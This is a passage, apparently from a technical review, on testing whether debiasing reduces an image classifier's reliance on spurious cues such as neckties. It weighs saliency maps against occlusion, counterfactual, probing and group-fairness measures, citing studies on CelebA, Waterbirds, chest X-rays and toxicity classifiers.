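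Adebayo and colleagues also note that one version of LRP equals the gradient multiplied by the input in ReLU networks without constant terms. detoxai uses different rules by default, so the finding doesn't apply directly to the necktie study. An experimenter can test whether it applies by randomising the vanilla model's weights and measuring the region's saliency again. If the region has 22% of the saliency in the vanilla model and 20% in the random one, a fall to 21% after debiasing is very weak evidence that the model relies less on the region.

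The outcome of these checks also depends on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation also passed. The check should therefore use the same task and photographs as the comparison. Passing doesn't make a map trustworthy, because a model's saliency maps can be changed without changing its predictions.

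### Maps of models that ignore the shortcut

A more demanding test checks whether the saliency map changes when reliance disappears. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on X-rays and dog photographs. For some networks, they added a small text tag to every training picture of one class. They put the tag on test pictures and measured how often the prediction switched to that class. They classified networks that switched more than 85% of the time as relying on the tag, and those that switched less than 10% of the time as normal.

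They showed pictures with the tag to both kinds of network and compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The scores below measure structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Map | Hand X-rays: relies / normal | Knee X-rays: relies / normal | Dogs: relies / normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
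| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |

The difference in reliance between the two kinds of network is about as large as any debiasing method could achieve, yet their scores differ little. For dogs, the gradient maps of networks that ignored the tag resembled the ideal map only slightly more than those of networks that relied on it. Structural similarity compares whole maps, including areas that are blank in both, so the scores may understate the difference in the tag's share of the saliency. Even so, a debiasing method could successfully reduce a model's reliance on a necktie and still leave plenty of saliency there.

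*Feature salience* (2026) offers an explanation, arguing that maps reflect how conspicuous a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. Its example is a well-known classifier of horses and cars, whose LRP maps highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was correlated with one class, so many people took the maps as proof that LRP reveals shortcuts. If the paper is right, LRP might have highlighted the watermark even if it had carried no information about the class.

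Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study also found the opposite error. Some of their networks relied on a blurred background, but none of the map methods showed this reliably. In a study with 200 participants, people who saw SmoothGrad maps did not conclusively reject a network that relied on a shortcut, even when the researchers had told them which shortcuts to look for. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. The necktie comparison is easier than the cases in either paper because the experimenter knows the suspected cue and its location.

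A saliency map can also miss a cue when the model relies on the cue's absence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to use a patch added to training pictures and often classified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep because there was no patch to highlight. A classifier that detects smiling could likewise treat a missing tie as evidence, and its map might then show nothing unusual at the neck.

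*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that averaging maps over a dataset can hide a cue whose position varies between images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by saliency, and uses permutation tests to compare different models' rankings over the whole dataset. This gives firmer evidence that the maps differ than looking at examples does, but because it compares only maps, it does not show whether the models' reliance differs.

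### Features that share a place or repeat each other

A saliency map shows where the evidence is, but not which feature the network uses there. In the eyeglasses case from Serianni and colleagues, different features around the eyes gave maps that overlapped by 0.86, although the predictions correlated at only 0.26.

The same ambiguity affects a comparison of saliency before and after debiasing. Suppose the vanilla model uses both the tie and the contrast between collar and jacket. If debiasing removes only its use of the contrast, saliency in the rectangle falls, but the model still depends on the tie.

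The same information can also appear in several parts of an image. Serianni and colleagues' lipstick classifier gave weight to the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. Its saliency map overlapped with the "Male" map at 0.94, and its predictions correlated with those for "Male" at −0.88. Serianni and colleagues suggest that this correlation drew the network away from the mouth. Low saliency on the lips would therefore be poor evidence that a classifier had stopped using gender.

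### Covering or replacing the region

The most direct test is to remove the tie from each test photograph and measure how much the score changes. Painting a plain shirt over the tie is better than covering it with a grey rectangle, because the network may react to the rectangle. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) describes this as a general problem with masking, since most models can't fully ignore part of their input and a masked area still affects the output.

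Any edit may change the score a little, so the test needs a placebo. For a necktie, the placebo could be a different necktie painted into the same place. The effect of the tie is then roughly

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |f(x_i) - f(x_i^{\text{no tie}})| - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |f(x_i) - f(x_i^{\text{other tie}})|,$$

where $f$ is the smiling score and $x_i$ is one of $n$ photographs of people in ties. Reliance has fallen if $D$ is clearly smaller for the debiased model than for both the vanilla model and the control that had the same extra training.

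*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows how much the placebo matters. Its automatic test for shortcuts edited images and compared the resulting change in score with the change from irrelevant pixel-level edits. The test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. When Alavi used placebos for the comparison instead, the test flagged none of them.

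In this example with invented numbers, saliency halves but the effect of the tie stays the same. Let $t$ be the visibility of the tie, from 0 (painted out) to 1 (fully visible). In the vanilla model, the tie adds $2t$ to the smiling score. In the debiased model, the tie's contribution rises with a slope of 3 until $t = 0.5$ and with a slope of 1 after that. At $t = 1$ it is $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$, the same as in the vanilla model.

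| Invented numbers | Vanilla | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient with the tie fully visible | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Score change, tie removed | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Score change, other tie (placebo) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Effect of the tie ($D$) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A gradient map would show a 50% fall, although the model relies on the tie as much as before. The gradient falls because debiasing has moved the steep part of the model's response to images where the tie is half visible, which is the weakness of gradient penalties described earlier. Integrated Gradients with a tie-free baseline would give 2.0 for both models.

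The score change has the scale problem described earlier, since halving all of a network's scores halves $D$ without changing any decision. Counting flipped predictions avoids this problem but can miss cues that carry the same information as each other. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs with eight planted shortcuts, including a coloured tint and a border. Randomising one shortcut rarely flipped a prediction, because the other seven still favoured the original class. A test that counted flips found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test based on score changes found all eight. Both measures are therefore worth reporting, and suspected cues are worth covering together as well as one at a time.

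### Inserting the attribute

The reverse test adds a tie to photographs of people without one. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study uses this test to define reliance. If the shortcut goes with class $j$, their spurious score is

$$P\big(\hat y(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\big),$$

where $x^{+}$ is the picture $x$ with the shortcut added and $\hat y$ is the predicted class. A debiased model should have a lower score than the vanilla model on the same pictures, ideally close to the rate at which an irrelevant object, such as a brooch, changes the prediction.

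The experimenter should insert the attribute into pictures of every class, because a shortcut improves accuracy in the class it goes with. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found this with ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 classes. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to all the validation pictures, a ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% overall but rose by 40 percentage points for cartons, so a test on cartons alone would have made the watermark look helpful.

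An inserted object also hides what is behind it, so lower accuracy is not enough to show reliance. For one version of CLIP, the watermark cut accuracy by 4.4 points, but the average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 points. Most of the accuracy loss probably came from the watermark obscuring the picture. For ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, which is much better evidence of a shortcut. Evidence of reliance on neckties would be a shift towards the answer that went with ties in training.

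A pasted tie may also look unlike a real one, so a debiased network could ignore pasted ties and still respond to real ones. Lower reliance should therefore reduce the effect of both inserting and removing ties. The watermark test was fairly robust to this problem because the added text still worked as a cue even though it differed from the text in the training pictures.

### Counterfactual images

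For gender or race, there is no single object to remove. The experimenter needs two versions of a picture that differ only in the attribute, usually from a generative model. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, propose a procedure for chest X-rays:

1. Train a generative model to encode each X-ray in a form that carries as little information as possible about the protected attribute.
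2. Generate a version of the X-ray for each value of the attribute, keeping the rest of the code fixed.
3. Run the diagnostic model on all the versions.
4. Use a statistical test to decide whether its predictions depend on the attribute.

On synthetic data, the test flagged 96.1% of biased models and 22.0% of fair ones. Biased models were about 4.4 times as likely as fair ones to be flagged, and fair models were 20 times as likely as biased ones to pass. A pass after debiasing would therefore be good evidence that a model is fair, though it would be less good at ruling out a weak dependence, which is harder to detect. On two collections of real X-rays, the test flagged about 96% of strongly biased models and about 15% of the least biased ones.

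To measure how far reliance has fallen, the experimenter needs to compare how much the vanilla and debiased models' predictions change on the same pairs of images, because a pass or a flag doesn't measure this. If the edits work, a smaller change for the debiased model means that reliance has fallen.

An edit can fail by changing too much or too little. In Denton and colleagues' experiment, adding makeup also changed the hair. Alavi replaced backgrounds with a text-guided editor and used another model to check the results. The edits damaged the main object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits switched the background to the other type. A model that relied heavily on backgrounds could therefore appear to rely on them very little. Before testing the debiased model, it makes sense to confirm that a separate classifier detects the attribute change and that people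 see no other change.

### Retraining without the region

An experimenter can also crop the region out of every picture and retrain the models. A classifier that detects smiles can't rely on ties if it is trained on photos cropped above the collar. If cropping changes the vanilla model's subgroup accuracies a lot but hardly changes those of a model trained with the debiasing method, the method had probably removed most of the region's influence.

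In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) tested cropping on heart scans. They trained networks to outline parts of the heart, using scans from 4,221 White subjects and 15 Black subjects. Earlier work had traced much of the difference between the groups' images to areas outside the heart. With full scans, the median Dice score was 0.050 higher for White subjects than for Black subjects. With scans cropped to the heart, the difference was 0.028, and both groups' scores were higher.

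The surroundings may have contributed to the gap, but they don't explain all of it. Cropping also made the task easier, which could narrow the gap even if the original network had not used the surroundings. Training the network on Black subjects as often as White ones cut the gap to 0.003 on full scans. In a test on 84 patients from a London hospital, the gap was 0.007 with full scans and 0.014 with cropped ones, and neither was statistically significant.

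Cropping is the least direct of these tests because it requires training a new network. A network trained on images with the tie cropped out may learn to use beards or hair instead, so the original may have relied on the tie even if the result is unchanged. The crop's position can also carry information. Lee and colleagues' deployable version uses a first network to find the heart in the full scan, so the surroundings can still affect where the crop falls.

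### Attributes that stay readable

Probing tests whether a simple classifier can predict the attribute from a model's internal features. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) probed the 512 numbers that CLIP uses to represent a face and compared two post-hoc debiasing methods. SFID substitutes neutral values for the 100 numbers that best predict the attribute, while their own method removes whole directions from the representation.

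| Attribute | Chance | Before debiasing | After SFID | After removing 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.0% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 59.3% |
| Race | 14.3% | 71.4% | 70.9% | 19.1% |
| Age | 11.1% | 60.2% | 59.6% | 29.6% |

After SFID, a probe could still predict the attributes almost as well as before, because information about them was spread over far more than 100 numbers. Removing directions worked much better, but it also removed other information. For example, taking out ten directions for race lowered the probe's accuracy on gender from 94.7% to 68.3%.

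As in the earlier example of colour and shape, none of this shows that CLIP's answers depend on the attribute. Suppose the score for "smiling" is $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the representation of the face and $w$ is a fixed vector for the label. Removing the attribute directions takes away a part $x_A$ of the representation, so the score changes by

$$w \cdot (x - x_A) - w \cdot x = -\,w \cdot x_A.$$

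If $w$ is at right angles to the attribute directions, $w \cdot x_A$ is zero for every face. Removing those directions would then lower the probe's accuracy from 94.7% to 59.3% without changing the score, so the score can't depend on them. Otherwise, the score does use them, and $w \cdot x_A$ is how much they contribute to each face's score.

Low probe accuracy also doesn't prove that debiasing has succeeded. These probes were linear, and another kind of classifier might still find the attribute. In the brain-scan experiment, unlearning reduced the group predictor's accuracy to chance, but much of the error gap remained.

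### When one shortcut replaces another

Even if a model really does rely less on the tie, it may be no less dependent on gender, because it may use other cues. Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study this problem. Each picture shows a car on a city or country background with another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside it. The task is to classify the car's body type. In training, the background and the object each match the body type 95% of the time.

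Researchers measured how far accuracy fell when only the background or only the object was mismatched. The methods they tested included Group DRO, which trains a network to do well on the group it performs worst on and needs labels for the shortcut.

| Training | Accuracy lost, background mismatched | Accuracy lost, object mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 |
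| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 |

Correcting for one cue more than doubled the loss from the other. Three other methods that use shortcut labels had the same problem. Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate last layer for each kind of edited picture and combines the layers' outputs. It reduced the losses to 2.1 and 2.7 points, but the experimenter has to know in advance which shortcuts to edit.

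The evidence for the same effect on ImageNet is weaker. The watermark raised the model's accuracy on cartons by 30 points before training on pictures with altered textures and by 36 points after. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

Li and colleagues describe these results as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut, but Alavi offers another explanation. In a simplified linear model, a picture's margin is

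$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{disagree}} s_j,$$

where $s_{\text{core}}$ is the strength of the legitimate evidence and $s_j$ is the strength of each shortcut that debiasing has not removed. The prediction is right when $M$ is positive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the mouth has a strength of 1.5 and the tie and lapels have 2 each. If the tie agrees with the true label and the lapels disagree, the margin is $1.5 + 2 - 2 = 1.5$. Once debiasing removes the tie, it is $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$, and the prediction is wrong. The network gives the lapels no more weight than before, but the tie no longer cancels them out.

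Alavi found the predicted pattern in composite bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training on pictures with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, so that measure alone would not have shown the loss.

A larger error gap for another cue doesn't prove that the model has come to rely on it more. Testing this requires editing that cue directly and comparing how much the edit changes the score before and after debiasing. In the necktie study, this would mean running the replacement test on lapels, hair and beards as well as ties. If the effect of ties falls while the effect of lapels grows, the model has substituted lapels for ties.

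## Whether a fall in saliency goes with fairer predictions

A debiasing method can reduce a model's reliance on a region without narrowing the error gap between groups, and vice versa. For example, a classifier that shifts its reliance from ties to lapels may still make more mistakes on one group than on the other.

### The claim of a two-way link

Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that methods which move saliency away from the necktie also tend to score better on equalized odds, and vice versa. They call this relationship "bidirectional."

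Some evidence supports both parts of the claim, that training for fairness lowers saliency in the region and that targeting the network's representation of ties narrows the gap. Zhang and colleagues' adversarial method had the smallest gap and also lowered saliency. A-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which have no fairness objective, also narrowed the gap.

Threshold adjustment can't change the saliency map, so a link between lower saliency and fairer predictions can hold only for methods that change the network's computation. Among these, Zhang and colleagues' method had the fairest predictions but changed the average maps only modestly. The ClArC methods moved the most saliency, and the study calls their fairness gaps "competitive".

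The study's text gives no figure for the correlation between the fall in saliency and the change in the gap, and five methods are too few to estimate it well. Even a close match between the methods' rankings on the two measures would be weak evidence of a link. If the rankings were random, they would match exactly 1 time in 120, with at most one swap of neighbours 5 times in 120 (about 4%), and with at most two separate swaps of neighbours 8 times in 120 (about 7%).

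Pooling the 25 results from all five values of $\phi$ would give a misleading correlation. The gap grew with $\phi$ for every method, and the networks' use of ties probably did too. Saliency and the gap could therefore rise together across values of $\phi$ even if, at any one value, larger falls in saliency brought no extra fairness. A better test would fix $\phi$, apply each method at several strengths with several seeds, and compare the change in saliency with the change in the gap.

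A correlation in that test still wouldn't mean that moving saliency makes predictions fairer. A saliency map only describes the network. A method that weakens the network's use of ties may change both the map and the error rates.

### Four possible outcomes

There is a documented case for each combination of outcomes, although the one in the bottom right is only an approximate fit.

| | Gap shrinks | Gap stays about the same |
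|---|---|---|
| Saliency in the region falls | Reweighing, on simulated brain scans | Separate group models, on the same scans |
| Saliency in the region doesn't fall | Threshold adjustment; unlearning, when the bias effect was far from the disease | RR-ClArC in a vision transformer, with an inserted timestamp |

The brain-scan cases come from Stanley and colleagues. For group models, the table uses the ordinary equalized-odds gap, without subtracting the gap of the unbiased twin. The timestamp case comes from Pahde and colleagues, who measured accuracy on images with the artifact, not a gap between groups of people. Methods that change neither measure are probably more common than the literature suggests, because researchers have little reason to publish them.

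A simple model shows how all four can happen. Suppose a tie adds $w$ to the smiling score, and consider only people who are smiling. Let $\tau_1$ be the threshold for people with ties and $\tau_0$ the threshold for people without. The average amount by which scores exceed the threshold then differs between the two groups by

$$D = w + \delta - (\tau_1 - \tau_0),$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in average score that comes from everything except the tie. A map of the necktie region estimates $w$ at best, while the difference in true positive rates depends on $D$ and on how widely the scores vary within each group.

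If $\delta$ is close to zero, as it was by design in the brain scans, reducing $w$ also reduces $D$. Threshold adjustment changes $\tau_1 - \tau_0$ but not $w$. With group models, $\delta$ contributes to $D$ in place of $w$, because each model learns its own group's base rate. For the earlier base rates of 80% and 20%, this adds $\ln 4$ to one group's logits and $-\ln 4$ to the other's. That difference of about 2.8 would remain even if neither model responded to ties.

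Lowering $w$ can also widen the gap. With equal thresholds, $w = 2$ and $\delta = -1$, the difference is 1. Halving the tie's contribution closes the gap, but removing it gives a difference of $-1$, as large as before but in favour of the other group.

### Planted backgrounds and real faces

Serianni and colleagues compared saliency with accuracy in two settings and found a clear relationship in only one, the Waterbirds experiment described earlier. In that experiment, they varied how often the background matched the bird in the training pictures and kept the background uninformative in the test pictures.

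| Background matches the bird | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

Over the same range, the bird mask score fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Worst-group accuracy held steady up to 70% and then fell steeply, so a weak correlation in the training data did not visibly harm the worst group.

This comparison has the same limitation as pooling over $\phi$, because the experimenters changed the training data and both measures changed as a result. A stricter test would be whether, among the 20 networks trained at a single level, those with less saliency on the bird also had lower worst-group accuracy.

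Serianni and colleagues studied 17 CelebA labels that each correspond to a part of the face, such as the mouth for "smiling". For each label, they compared the mask score for the correct part with the worst-group accuracy when the photographs were split by label and gender. The two measures were not strongly correlated. The eyeglasses classifier scored high on both, but the lipstick classifier had fairly high worst-group accuracy and a rather low mask score, because it gave weight to much of the face.

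The result is weaker evidence against a link than it may appear. It comes from comparing 17 different tasks without any debiasing, and some tasks are harder than others whatever the network relies on. Groups could also be as small as about 45 photographs, because Serianni and colleagues left out only those with less than 1% of a test set of about 4,500. An accuracy of 80% measured on 45 photographs has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Saliency and fairness could still change together when a researcher debiases one of these classifiers.

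Waterbirds gives a cleaner link partly because the researchers paste each bird onto its background. The background can't change the bird's shape or the accuracy of its label, so $\delta$ should be small. The bird and the background also make up the whole picture, so any saliency that moves off one must move to the other. In a portrait, saliency that moves off the tie can move to the mouth, but it can also move to a beard or a lapel.

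Serianni and colleagues cite earlier work that found that CelebA's labels for traits such as big lips and heavy makeup are inconsistent, and that 13 of its 40 labels have extreme gender imbalance. CelebA also has no label for some relevant traits, such as hair length.

Serianni and colleagues' mustache classifier shows that a network can use gender heavily without making many errors in one of the groups. On faces not labelled male, its map overlapped with the "Male" map at 0.94, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 on male faces. The researchers take this as a sign that the network relied on gender to answer. But hardly any of the faces not labelled male have a mustache, so a network that used gender to answer "no" would almost always be right about them. Its errors would be mainly on male faces, because being male doesn't determine whether someone has a mustache.

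### Gaps with other causes

Label errors can create a gap in measured true positive rates even for a perfect classifier. Suppose one in ten of the people with ties who are labelled as smiling are not smiling, and all other labels are correct. A perfect smile detector would have a measured true positive rate of 90% for people with ties and 100% for people without. No debiasing method could close this gap by reducing the detector's reliance on ties, because the detector doesn't rely on them.

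Unequal image quality can have a similar effect. Suppose that smiling people score 1 on average and unsmiling people score −1, with a threshold of 0. The scores have a standard deviation of 1 in the group with sharp photographs and 2 in the group with blurry ones. If the scores are normally distributed, the true positive rates are 84% and 69%, and the false positive rates are 16% and 31%. The equalized-odds gap is 15 points, although the average scores are the same in both groups and the network never uses group membership.

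Brown, Tomasev and colleagues list both of these causes in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022). They add that a condition may look different, or be harder to recognise, in one group. For example, female pattern hair loss differs from the male pattern, so a network with too few examples of one pattern will miss more cases of it.

### Testing the link across many networks

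Brown and colleagues also developed a way to test whether a gap comes from use of the attribute. They trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays, and added a second output that predicted age. They scaled the gradient from this output up or down, or reversed its sign, to make the network's internal features carry more or less information about age. With 25 settings and five seeds for each, they trained 125 networks for this one task.

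They then measured how well a new final layer could predict age from each network's features, and how steeply that network's error rates changed with age. If a network's use of age causes the disparity, networks with less age information should be fairer. They repeated the test with other data, and one of these repeats tested race. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks with more information about the attribute were less fair.

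| Task and attribute | Rank correlation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion and age, original data | 0.22 | Yes |
| Effusion and age, correlation strengthened | 0.67 | Yes |
| Effusion and age, balanced data | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart and race | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne and age | 0.18 | No |

The acne result is the most surprising, because varying the age information in the networks' features had no clear effect on the disparity in error rates. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, the features carried a lot of information about age, and the error rates differed strongly by age. Anyone who had seen only the correlation between acne and age and the gap in error rates would probably have blamed a shortcut.

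The amount of encoded information also predicted fairness poorly across datasets. Among effusion networks whose features predicted age to within about nine years, the average disparity was 1.6% per decade of age with balanced training data and 47% with the strengthened correlation. Saliency may well have the same problem, so a network with 10% of its saliency in the region could show a large disparity in one dataset and none in another.

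These experiments measured encoding, so they can't settle the claim about saliency. But an experimenter could use the same design for neckties, replacing the age measure with the necktie region's share of saliency and checking whether that share tracks the equalized-odds gap across a hundred or so networks trained on the same data.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, ran a similar but larger study of 3,456 chest X-ray networks, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training algorithms. For the five task and attribute pairs they list, the correlation between encoding of the attribute and the fairness gap ranged from 0.59 to 0.82. They varied the training settings without targeting encoding directly, so some other difference between the networks could explain part of the correlation.

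Theory supports a link in only one direction. The earlier bound for adversarial training implies that features guarantee equalized odds if they reveal nothing about the group beyond what the true label reveals. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) nevertheless concludes that such features are neither necessary nor sufficient for broader fairness. Low saliency in a region doesn't guarantee even equalized odds, because the features can still differ between groups for reasons outside the region.

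### Identity words in place of image regions

The most complete comparison of explanations with fairness comes from research on text models. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied language models that classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Words that name a race, gender or religion correspond to the necktie region, and each word's attribution score corresponds to pixel saliency.

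They measured fairness at the individual and group levels. Individual unfairness is how much the predicted probability changes when they swap a comment's identity words for those of another group. Because the swap is an intervention on the input, this measures reliance in this report's terms. The group measures compare accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates between comments about different groups.

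Wang and colleagues first tested whether attributions could identify a model's biased predictions, and the best methods did this well. In one test, they split 4,000 predictions about race-related comments in half by the size of the gradient on the identity words. Swapping those words changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with larger gradients and 0.09 points in the other half. Methods that used the size of the attribution did much better than those that averaged signed values, which fits the earlier warning about sign.

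Attributions were much less useful for choosing the fairest model. The researchers ranked seven versions of one kind of language model and four of another by their average attribution to identity words. No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness on a few hundred validation comments. For the group measures, neither attributions nor the gaps measured on the validation comments predicted the models' order on the test set better than chance.

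Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes how a model behaves and so affects its attributions, which makes scores from different models hard to compare. If they are right, this matters for the necktie study, which compares a vanilla model with a debiased one. Saliency maps could work well for finding the photographs on which one classifier depends most on ties and still be unreliable for deciding which of two classifiers depends on them less.

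Their third experiment is the nearest equivalent to the claim that reducing saliency improves fairness. They added a penalty on the attribution to identity words:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}.$$

The penalty consistently narrowed the gap in false negative rates for race, gender and religion. It also narrowed the accuracy gap for gender and lowered individual unfairness for race, usually with little drop in accuracy. These results are better evidence than a fall in attribution would be, because the training loss doesn't include any of these fairness measures.

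However, Wang and colleagues chose the value of $\alpha$ that best balanced accuracy and fairness on validation data. In 2020, Dimanov and colleagues had tuned a similar penalty for accuracy alone and got different results, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the tuning. Wang and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that an attribution penalty can improve fairness when someone uses a fairness measure to set its strength, but it doesn't show that lower attribution automatically makes predictions fairer.

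Another of their results shows reliance and group fairness moving in opposite directions. They trained one of the models, BERT, on extra copies of the comments with the identity words swapped. These are its results for race, in percentage points:

| | Ordinary training | With swapped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Individual unfairness | 3.17 | 0.50 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 0.50 | 5.88 |
| Gap in false negative rate | 10.04 | 18.45 |

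The predictions became much less sensitive to the identity words, but both error gaps grew. An offsetting difference elsewhere in the comments, like the negative $\delta$ above, could explain this, though the experiment doesn't test it. For religion, however, the same training lowered individual unfairness and both error gaps.

### Suppressing a biased concept

A method can also find and remove the right internal direction without helping the worst-performing group. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) looked for biased concepts in trained image classifiers without using labels for the bias. They broke each network's activations on small image patches into a few recurring components, which they call concepts. For pictures the network had misclassified, they then calculated how its activations would have to change to correct the answer.

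They treated a concept as biased if the correction tended to add it when the network had missed a class and remove it when the network had wrongly predicted that class. For example, if a network relies on water to recognise waterbirds, the correction adds the water concept when the network misses a waterbird. They then subtracted the biased concepts from the network's activations at each prediction, without retraining. As a control, they subtracted the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

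The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over ten seeds. For coloured digits, the three rows differ in which held-out pictures the researchers used to find the concepts.

| Task | Before | Biased concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| Digits, same colour bias as in training | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
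| Digits, no colour bias | 31.2 | 15.0 | 4.6 |
| Digits, different colour bias | 31.2 | 30.4 | 19.1 |

Removing the biased concepts helped on Waterbirds and CelebA but never raised the average on coloured digits. The uncertainties on the digits reach about 13 points, so 23.0 is not clearly worse than 31.2. Vitry and colleagues think that the network represented colour and digit shape together, so removing colour also removed information it needed to recognise the digit, which is the collateral damage described earlier. Removing random concepts did even more harm, which suggests that the method found directions related to colour.

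The CelebA gain is hard to attribute to gender as the dataset labels it, because none of the concepts correlated with the gender label above 0.4, and several seemed to capture hair length or shape. Suppressing them may have helped because hair length carries some information about gender. The test set also contained only 180 blond men, presumably the worst-performing group, so an accuracy near 50% for them would have a standard error of 3.7 points.

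Vitry and colleagues compared accuracy, but not saliency, before and after suppression, so their results don't fit in the four-outcome table. But they weaken the assumption that removing a biased feature from the computation will make the predictions fairer, which underlies one half of the two-way claim.

### When one measure can replace the other

Measuring each group's error rate is a more direct way to find out whether error rates differ than using a saliency map, and it usually takes less work, though it requires group labels for the test photographs. The result depends on the measure, so it is best to choose one before looking at the results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a case on CelebA where retraining the last layer raised the average accuracy across groups but slightly lowered worst-group accuracy.

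A saliency map can replace a direct measurement of the gap only as a screening tool. Suppose a company has no group labels for its new photographs, but earlier tests with labels showed that saliency on ties rose and fell with the gap across many networks of the same design. Higher saliency on ties in the new photographs would be a good reason to collect labels, but lower saliency would not be enough to show that the classifier is fair, because label errors, image quality or another cue could still cause a gap.

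A smaller gap can indicate lower reliance when an experimenter has planted the only relevant difference between the groups and the debiasing method has no way to offset it. The simulated brain scans with reweighing come close to this. With ordinary photographs, a network may have closed the gap by using the attribute in the opposite direction. *BiasFlow* (2026) similarly notes that high worst-group accuracy doesn't by itself show that the network's internal features ignore the attribute.

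Both measures are necessary when someone claims that a classifier became fairer because it stopped using the attribute, or plans to use the classifier on a different population. Yang and colleagues compared the fairness of their X-ray networks on the original data with their fairness on data from other hospitals. Across 16 pairings of task and attribute, the correlation between the two was negative in five and only weakly positive in another three. Networks that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in the new settings, so examining a network's internals can be useful even when its original fairness gap is small.

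When the two measures disagree, what to check next depends on which one improved. If the gap has closed but saliency on the tie remains, the experimenter can check whether the groups have separate thresholds, then run the tie-removal test. If saliency has fallen but the gap remains, it makes more sense to test for a substitute cue, compare the groups' base rates, have people relabel a sample of photographs from each group, and check whether one group's pictures are blurrier or darker.
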